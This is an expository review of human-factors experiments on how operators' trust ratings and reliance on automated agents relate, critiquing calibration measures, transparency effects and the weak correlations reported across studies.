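An agent's overall reliability can be a poor benchmark for trust ratings if operators use the agent selectively. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) modelled a task in which people looked for a red circle in an aerial image. They could get a direction from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds, or from an automated assistant, which answered at once and was right 70 per cent of the time.

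Before choosing, people saw the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors behind it, or both. The assistant failed if the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor, so anyone who saw both facts could learn to predict every failure. Sixteen people had done the task in an earlier study and estimated the assistant's reliability in per cent. Lebiere and colleagues compared their average estimates with those of a computer model:

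| Information shown | People's estimate | Model's estimate | Assistant right when the model chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% | 79% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% | 82% |

People's estimates exceeded the assistant's overall reliability of 70 per cent in all four conditions, and by more when they had more information. Transparency may not have made calibration worse, though, because people saw the assistant's directions only when they chose it. With both facts available, they could avoid it when it was likely to fail, so it would be right more than 70 per cent of the time when they used it. If they chose about as well as the model did, an estimate of 80 or 82 per cent accurately summarised their experience.

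An experimenter can remove the ambiguity by asking two questions, one about all the assistant's directions and one about those the operator used.

Lebiere and colleagues call the figure in the last column positive predictive power. They also report negative predictive power, which is the share of occasions on which the assistant would have failed, out of those when someone avoided it. They prefer this pair to d' because it accounts for how often the assistant is right. Like overall accuracy, though, positive predictive power gives an undeservedly high score to an operator who accepts everything from a reliable assistant.

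### How the model forms its estimate

Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues had presented the model earlier, in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*. It has no special mechanism for trust. It stores each trial as a memory of the information shown, the choice made and the outcome. To make a new choice, it averages the outcomes of past trials, giving more weight to trials that are recent, frequent or similar to the present one. Before random noise is added, a single memory is half as strong when it is four times as old. To get an overall estimate of reliability, the researchers compute this weighted average without specifying any age or number of sensors.

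The model's estimates differed from people's by just under 3 points on average and by 6 at most. The researchers used standard settings for memory and noise rather than tuning them to fit. However, they had developed the model with the same human data, and four averages are easy to match. Guessing 78 per cent for every condition would have missed by just over 3 points on average. The model reproduces the general level of people's estimates, but there is little evidence that it predicts how different displays change them.

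Lebiere and colleagues also simulated an attack that made the assistant fail at random, which lowered its reliability from 70 to about 63 per cent. The model turned to the commander more often, by 8 to 12 percentage points, which the researchers describe as quite rational. But its stated estimate, averaged over the four conditions, fell only from roughly 79.5 to 78. A calibration score based on the model's choices would therefore show that it adapted, while one based on its estimates would show hardly any change. The simulation doesn't show whether people would do the same, but an experiment could test this by asking for estimates before and after a similar fall in reliability.

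### Scoring against the operator's own ability

An operator deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know how well they would do without it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) therefore defines over-trust and under-trust by comparing the agent with the operator. Over-trust means that the operator believes the agent is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. Under-trust means that the operator believes the agent is worse than they are when it is actually better.

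Okamura and Yamada's definition can classify trust differently from the percentage scores. Suppose an agent is right 50 per cent of the time and an operator working alone is right 75 per cent of the time. If the operator estimates the agent's accuracy at 60 per cent and their own at 75, they overestimate the agent by 10 points but still do the work themselves, so this is not over-trust under the definition. If they correctly estimate the agent's accuracy at 50 per cent but their own at only 45, they will hand over the task. This counts as over-trust, although the operator is wrong only about their own ability.

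The researchers tested their approach with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between using the drone's automatic inspection and checking the road image themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50 per cent. An on-screen indicator showed the change. Participants had read in the instructions that people averaged 75 per cent on their own.

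Okamura and Yamada treated a choice of automatic inspection during the storm as a sign that a participant rated the drone above themselves. They did not ask participants to rate the drone's reliability or their own ability. The software recorded over-trust if a participant made that choice and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups then got a warning, which was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no warning.

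| Group | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Participants who received no warning did not significantly increase their manual inspections (p = 0.28), even though the display showed that the drone had become unreliable. The written message had the largest effect. It was the only warning that led to significantly more manual inspections during the storm than no warning, and only the group that received it was significantly better at telling potholes from sound road. Differences in the share of correct results were not significant (p = 0.18).

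Choosing the drone is weak evidence of trust here. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight between checkpoints another 10. Inspecting all 22 checkpoints manually would therefore take 550 seconds, and the limit was 510. There was time for about 14 manual inspections, so the limit does not explain every automatic one, but a participant could have known that the drone was unreliable and still used it to save time. The researchers suggest multiplying the operator's ability by a factor that reflects how much the operator wants to do the task personally, and they leave the size of that factor to future experiments.

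The effect of the message is also hard to interpret, because a participant told that a choice might be bad may switch without changing their opinion of the drone. Asking participants to estimate the drone's reliability before and after the warning would show whether their trust had changed or only their behaviour. The experiment lost 78 of its 194 participants, mostly people who flew the drone too far from the checkpoints, so the results describe those who could handle the controls.

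Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, applies the same definitions to pilots who supervise an autonomous aircraft in a dogfight. He states in his slides that any kind of warning improved trust calibration in the drone experiment, but the comparisons with the no-warning group don't fully support this claim. Unlike in scripted experiments, nobody knows the autonomy's actual reliability in a particular dogfight, so a separate program has to estimate its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reports that this estimate was difficult to compute and needs to be reliable to be useful. A wrong estimate can lead the pilot to trust the aircraft too much or too little.

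### Feedback on trust in the vehicle task

The University of Western Australia researchers also tried giving operators feedback on their trust. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, every participant used both a low-transparency and a high-transparency display, but only some received feedback. When those participants' trust was inappropriate, they got a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The main score was how accurately participants used the advice.

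The feedback did not improve this score or make the transparent display more useful. Higher transparency did improve accuracy, shorten decision times, lower perceived workload and raise trust.

The contrast with the drone experiment may come from what participants could do about the message. During the storm, the drone was right half the time and people inspecting manually were right 86 per cent of the time, so participants could easily improve by switching to manual inspection. In the vehicle task, the agent was mostly reliable, so always rejecting its advice would have meant rejecting mostly correct recommendations. Participants had to find the particular recommendations that were wrong, and being told to check carefully is little help to someone who has already compared the vehicles and missed the error.

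The feedback could have failed to change what participants believed about the agent, or it could have corrected their beliefs without helping them spot mistakes. Accuracy scores would be the same in both cases, so the null result does not show that calibration is unimportant. Participants' estimates of the agent's reliability before and after the feedback would distinguish the two cases.

### Twenty-four million simulated decisions

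*When to Trust the Machine* (Hani, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) reports that full transparency reduced calibration error by 42.5 per cent in a simulation with no human participants. In each of 24,000 runs, a computer program played the driver and made 1,000 decisions about advice from a simulated driving assistant, for a total of 24 million decisions.

The assistant was right 60, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. It gave no explanation, a confidence figure, a brief reason, or both the figure and the reason with a statement of uncertainty. Each simulated driver had a trust level between 0 and 1. The researchers defined trust on the same scale as reliability, so the calibration error could be calculated as the absolute difference between the two. The error averaged 0.454 without transparency and 0.261 with full transparency.

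Hani and colleagues also set how fast trust would change. The learning rate averaged 0.30 after an error and 0.10 after a success, so trust fell faster than it rose. They list this asymmetry among the patterns that confirmed the simulation was realistic, but the learning rates they chose made it almost inevitable. They cite Okamura and Yamada as evidence that people behave this way, but the drone experiment only lowered the agent's reliability and never raised it again, so it could not have compared the loss of trust with its recovery.

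A simple version of such a model shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose trust moves 10 per cent of the way towards 1 after each success and 30 per cent of the way towards 0 after each error. If the assistant's reliability is p, trust settles at an average of:

average trust = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.3(1 − p))

This gives 0.75 for an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.44 for 70 per cent and 0.33 for 60 per cent, so the simulated drivers trust every assistant too little. If the two learning rates are equal, average trust settles at exactly 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. A programmer could therefore make transparency improve calibration by having it bring the two rates closer together. The method section of *When to Trust the Machine* does not give the equation for trust or explain how transparency enters it. But a program cannot understand an explanation, so any benefit of transparency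 must come from a rule the researchers wrote.

For the same reason, the very small p-values are not evidence about drivers. More runs give a more precise estimate of the rules' consequences, but they cannot show that the rules are right. Transparency "explained" 73 per cent of the variance in calibration error (a partial figure that sets aside the effect of reliability) because of how strongly the program made trust depend on transparency. A simulation like this can show what would follow if people updated their trust in a certain way and suggest which conditions are worth testing. Hani and colleagues call for experiments with people to validate the findings. Lebiere and colleagues also simulated their operators, but they had human estimates to compare with the model's.

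Some of the published figures also conflict. The calibration error with full transparency is about 0.10 in the description of one graph and 0.238 in the text for the later trials. The count of under-trust errors, which the paper defines as rejections of correct advice, is harder to explain. With full transparency, the simulated drivers followed 429 in every 1,000 recommendations. Across the three assistants, about 733 in every 1,000 were correct. Even if every recommendation the drivers followed was correct, they must have rejected at least 304 correct ones, but the paper reports 10.4 such errors.

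## Why trust ratings and reliance diverge

Researchers want trust to match an agent's reliability largely because they expect trust to guide reliance. They expect an operator who trusts the agent too much to accept bad advice too often, and one who trusts it too little to reject good advice too often. But experiments that measure both trust and reliance often find that the two are only weakly related.

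### Better decisions without more trust

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 193 participants to four groups in the vehicle task. The Recommender was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable, and its display had either medium or high transparency. Both displays showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, but only the high-transparency display showed which hazards the Recommender had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Participants completed 120 missions, with feedback after each, and rated their trust once at the end on six items scored from 1 to 5.

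Participants had to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The Recommender could miscalculate the effect of a storm and still pick the better vehicle. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if a participant accepted a correct plan and judged the information correctly. They defined reliability just as strictly, so a Recommender with 65 or 90 per cent reliability could choose the right vehicle more often than that.

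| Measure | From 65% to 90% reliability | From medium to high transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.30 to 3.14 | No significant change |
| Hit rate | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant change | No significant change |
| Time for correct decisions | 17.2 to 14.3 s | 18.0 to 13.5 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | No significant change | 57.6 to 53.0 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 56.3 to 68.7 | 60.3 to 64.8 |

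High transparency made operators faster and more accurate but did not increase their trust in the Recommender. The feedback showed operators how often the Recommender was right, and a clearer display did not improve that record. If operators based their trust ratings on that record, the ratings should have stayed the same.

Some of the 0.84-point difference in trust between the reliability groups may come from the descriptions participants read, rather than from the Recommender's actual reliability. The 65 per cent groups had read that it was "only reasonably reliable", while the others had read that it was "highly reliable".

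Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency improved trust calibration. The trust ratings don't show this, because they differed between the two agents by about the same amount with either display. The conclusion is based on the hit rate, which was lower for the less reliable agent with the medium-transparency display but not significantly lower with the high-transparency one. They interpret this as transparency eliminating disuse of the less reliable agent. However, a participant who accepted a correct plan but misjudged the information also failed to score a hit, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to rejecting good advice.

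Even with the high-transparency display, operators were less likely to reject wrong plans from the more reliable agent. They rejected 65 per cent of the wrong plans from the agent that was 90 per cent reliable, compared with 76 per cent from the agent that was 65 per cent reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that operators checked the more reliable agent less closely, but they had no record of what operators looked at. The difference is also uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The effect of reliability on rejections did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.12). The more reliable agent gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, so each operator saw at most 12 wrong plans from it.

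### Trust from two sources

Gegoff and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that also varied reliability and transparency. Its 32 participants worked with a simulated swarm of unmanned vehicles that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, with or without transparency. Higher reliability increased trust, but it also led people to accept more wrong advice and to accept more advice without checking it. Transparency increased trust and the accuracy of people's decisions.

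Higher trust based on the swarm's reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, while higher trust based on its transparency was associated with more. In both cases, people who trusted the swarm more relied on it more and responded faster.

Combining the two sources can hide both relationships. Here are invented averages for the four conditions of such an experiment:

| Condition | Trust (1 to 7) | Correct rejections |
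|---|---|---|
| Less reliable, not transparent | 3 | 60% |
| More reliable, not transparent | 4 | 50% |
| Less reliable, transparent | 4 | 70% |
| More reliable, transparent | 5 | 60% |

The correlation between trust and correct rejections across these conditions is exactly zero. A researcher who reported only that figure would conclude that trust was unrelated to catching errors, although each manipulation changed both trust and correct rejections.

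The correlations in the swarm experiment do not show that trust affected rejections, because a transparent display might both help people catch mistakes and make them like the agent more. With 32 participants, the correlations are also imprecise. Still, the pattern is a reason for experimenters to ask separately about an agent's performance and how well the operator understands the agent, as Chancey's questionnaire does.

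The effect of transparency on trust varies between experiments. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Because this is an average, trust may not rise at all in some experiments.

### How closely trust and reliance correlate

The most direct pooled estimate comes from *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of published correlations between trust ratings and the use of automation. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted a system more did not necessarily depend on it more.

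An earlier version of the review, Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), lists 25 correlations between trust and following or using automation. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15. At that average, differences in trust account for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, someone with above-average trust has about a 55 per cent chance of being above average in reliance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

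The average correlation depends heavily on one study. Weighting the listed correlations by the number of participants gives about 0.16, but half of the weight comes from five entries for a study by Chien and colleagues. Two of these entries cover 360 people each and three cover 120 each, so the same 360 people may well be counted three times. Without that study, the weighted average is 0.10.

The correlation of 0.71 comes from only six people and could easily be due to chance. But correlations also vary among entries with at least 80 participants, from −0.22 to 0.44, and chance does not easily explain so wide a range. The relationship between trust and reliance seems to depend on the task, and the average of 0.15 does not describe any particular experiment very well.

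Patton also suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, because people who trusted automation more tended to look at it less. The average correlation was −0.31, based on three correlations from two studies with 41 people in total. With a sample that small, the correlation is only just distinguishable from zero. The average also excludes a study in which participants deliberately opened extra information, where greater trust went with more checking (0.35). This is not yet enough evidence to justify replacing trust ratings with eye movements.

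More recent experiments have also found little connection between trust ratings and reliance. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), 17 US Army aviators performed four simulated tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their Jian score after each trial predicted how long they used the automation. *Humans vs. Robots* reports that people's trust in a robot was unrelated to how much they used its pointing gestures to direct their attention. Neither study rules out a modest relationship, especially the aviator study, which had only 17 participants.

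### Self-confidence, workload and risk

Trust and reliance can diverge because operators differ in how confident they are in their own ability. Suppose one operator rates their trust in an agent at 5 out of 7 and their own ability at 7, while another rates them at 4 and 2. The second operator trusts the agent less but has more reason to use it. In Patton's warehouse-management experiment, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

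Self-confidence may partly explain why trust and use correlate at only 0.15, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. If use depended only on trust minus self-confidence, and the two were unrelated and varied equally, trust would correlate with use at 0.71. If trust and self-confidence correlated with each other at 0.5, the correlation between trust and use would be 0.50. It would fall to 0.15 if trust were one of about 44 equally important, unrelated influences on use.

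Workload can move trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that a harder task may make people depend more on an automated aid because they doubt they can manage without it. If the aid makes more mistakes on harder cases, their trust in it may fall at the same time. Wickens and Dixon compare this to someone in the water clinging to a concrete life preserver.

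The aviators' behaviour fits part of this account. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on automation when they reported higher workload, regardless of their level of trust. But the prompts appeared when their performance on a task fell below a threshold, so the aviators may have accepted them because they could see they were falling behind.

The few studies in Patton's review that varied workload had mixed results. In one, higher workload increased both trust and compliance, while reliance was highest when workload was low. In another, higher workload changed neither trust nor reliance, although people looked less at the automated task. Workload affects reliance in some settings, but these studies do not show how much it weakens the correlation between trust and reliance.

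Trust and reliance fell together in a driving experiment reported in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025). Forty people drove a simulated automated car in good weather and then in heavy rain. In the second drive, the car also swerved slightly within its lane, and participants believed that half their payment depended on their driving. They trusted the automation less in this riskier drive, took manual control more often and monitored it more closely. Because trust and reliance both fell, combining data from the two drives should strengthen the correlation between them. The swerves may also have made the automation look less competent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of risk.

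### One general rating and many decisions

Most trust questionnaires measure trust in the agent as a whole, while people choose case by case whether to rely on it. The aviators gave one Jian rating after each five-minute trial, but their use of automation varied widely across the four tasks. In 68 trials, they handed over resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. A single rating per trial cannot explain why the same person used automation for tracking but not for communications.

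Trust and behaviour may also change at different speeds. Ebinger and colleagues included two temporary failures in which the automated car swerved into the next lane. Participants monitored more closely during each failure and returned to normal when it ended. Their trust also fell at once but took longer to recover. Measurements taken soon after a failure would therefore have shown low trust alongside normal monitoring, even though both had responded to the failure.

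Trust ratings taken closer in time to the decisions can have a much stronger relationship with reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) matched each decision about AI advice with the person's most recent trust rating, then calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer at each level of trust. Across several tasks, the correlation between trust level and switching rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. People also accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high and rejected more correct advice when it was low.

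These correlations are much larger than 0.15 partly because the researchers averaged many decisions at each trust level. Suppose people rate their trust from 1 to 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each level, and the chance of switching rises steadily from 41 per cent at level 1 to 59 per cent at level 10. With enough decisions at each level, the ten averages would correlate almost perfectly with trust, but the correlation across individual decisions would be only about 0.11.

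Both correlations are correct. The first shows that switching rises steadily with trust, and the second shows that trust only weakly predicts what someone will do next. The first is useful to a designer adjusting a display for thousands of users, but it would not help much with deciding whether one operator is about to accept a mistake.

### How much measurement noise can explain

Trust ratings and acceptance rates both contain random error, which weakens the correlation between them. Statisticians estimate the size of this effect from the consistency of each measure, which is the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. They usually call this "reliability", but here "consistency" avoids confusion with the agent's accuracy. The formula is:

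observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust scores × consistency of reliance scores)

Suppose operators' long-run rates of accepting wrong advice average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each operator sees six wrong recommendations, the reliability of their observed rates is about 0.53. With 25, it rises to about 0.83.

If trust scores have a consistency of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.15 in the six-recommendation experiment implies a true correlation of about 0.22. Trust would then account for 5 per cent of the real variation in reliance instead of 2 per cent. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.15, the consistency of the reliance score would have to be about 0.07, making the score almost entirely chance. Poor measurement could therefore explain a weak result in a short experiment, but it doesn't convincingly explain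 the low average across many studies.

### When everyone uses the same agent

Many correlations between trust and behaviour come from groups of people who all worked with an equally reliable agent. Trust ratings can still vary widely within such a group. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the standard deviation within each group was about 0.7 points, not much less than the 0.84-point difference between the two agents. Most of that variation must have come from differences between the people or in how they used the scale.

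When an experiment compares agents of different reliability, that difference affects both trust and reliance. Patton reports that both generally rose with the agent's reliability. In the later review, Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence as reliability increased. The exact ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with percentages of advice accepted, but both increased. A transparency experiment could therefore find that trust and reliance move together across conditions even if their correlation across individuals is low.

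Trust and reliance don't always both change with reliability. The aviators used the automation about equally often whether it was set to be 70 or 90 per cent reliable. They may not have noticed the difference, because the trials lasted only five minutes and the researchers varied reliability partly by changing how quickly the automation responded.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, changed an automated aid's reliability much more. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or orange squares, saw the aid's answer and then gave a final answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

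Trust did not change significantly in either group. Dependence, measured by the switch fraction, tended to rise when the aid improved and fall when it got worse, and the two trends differed significantly. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust.

The result may have arisen without any change in how participants used the aid. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70 per cent of the time. When the aid disagrees, they switch 25 per cent of the time if their first answer was right and 40 per cent if it was wrong, because people are usually less sure of their wrong answers. If the aid is right 50 per cent of the time, the person's first answer was right in 35 of every 50 disagreements, and they switch in 29.5 per cent of all disagreements. If the aid is always right, it disagrees only when the person was wrong, so they switch in 40 per cent of disagreements.

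Dependence would therefore rise by about 10 points even if the person's trust and habits stayed the same. This is close to the change Holland and colleagues estimated for the group with the improving aid. Reporting switches separately for right and wrong first answers would show whether participants had become more willing to follow the aid.

The trust ratings may also be flat because participants could not tell how good the aid was. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance, and without it they would also have struggled to judge the aid's. An agent whose performance varies can create a link between trust and reliance only if operators can notice the variation.

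### Should experimenters still measure trust?

Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers cannot tell from trust ratings whether people rely on AI appropriately, so their review concentrates on behavioural measures. If a transparent display is supposed to help operators catch mistakes, an experimenter can count the mistakes they catch. A trust rating that accounts for 2 per cent of the variation in reliance is a poor substitute for that count. Still, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review also included subjective measures.

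Acceptance rates don't measure how relying on automation affects the operator. Patton describes two operators who depend equally on the same automation in a demanding job. One trusts it and can concentrate on other tasks, while the other has to use it without trusting it, which may cause stress and extra monitoring. Their acceptance rates could be identical, so an employer who looked only at those rates would miss a difference worth knowing about.

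Trust ratings might also help predict whether someone will use a system at all. In most transparency experiments, the agent is always present and participants can only accept or reject its recommendations. Outside the laboratory, operators may be able to switch the agent off or ask for a different one. That possibility is a good reason to keep measuring trust, but there is little evidence that ratings predict such choices.

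Patton lists six correlations from tasks where she classifies the behaviour as use of the automation. Their average, weighted by the number of participants, is only 0.04. The aviators could also switch automation on whenever they liked, and their trust ratings did not predict when they would. These were small experiments on moment-to-moment choices, though, and trust might matter more when someone decides whether to keep a system after using it for a month. Researchers could test this by collecting trust ratings and then letting operators choose whether to work with the agent in later sessions.

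*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues, more fundamentally, that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems it does not suit. The paper accepts that calibration is useful in a "small world", where the options, possible outcomes and goals are known. In a "large world", people may not know all the options or even what they want to achieve, so there may be no correct answer to score the agent against.

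Its main example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The aid was right about distance, so the hiker's trust in that recommendation was justified. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone experienced, and a calibration score would not account for those choices.

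The paper treats following advice as one of several strategies for dealing with uncertainty. It proposes that AI systems help people choose a strategy and work out their goals, as well as recommend an option. A study of such a system would have to judge how well the person had understood and structured the decision. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, partly because people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in an injury. It doesn't offer a measure that could replace calibration scores.

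Most transparency experiments are deliberately small worlds. The vehicle task has two options, known weights and a correct answer, so the objection does not invalidate its scores. But it limits how far researchers can apply those scores to real missions, where an operator might delay sending either vehicle or question whether the search area is right. Even then, the operator could still check parts of the agent's advice. An operator who cannot tell whether a mission is wise can learn how often the agent's fuel estimates are accurate, and calibrated trust in those estimates would be useful.

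The boundary can also be unclear in the laboratory. In the first convoy experiment, a participant who cared only about safety could reasonably have accepted every detour, including those the researchers scored as errors. Before describing such a participant's trust as badly calibrated, researchers need to check that the participant was pursuing the goal used for scoring.
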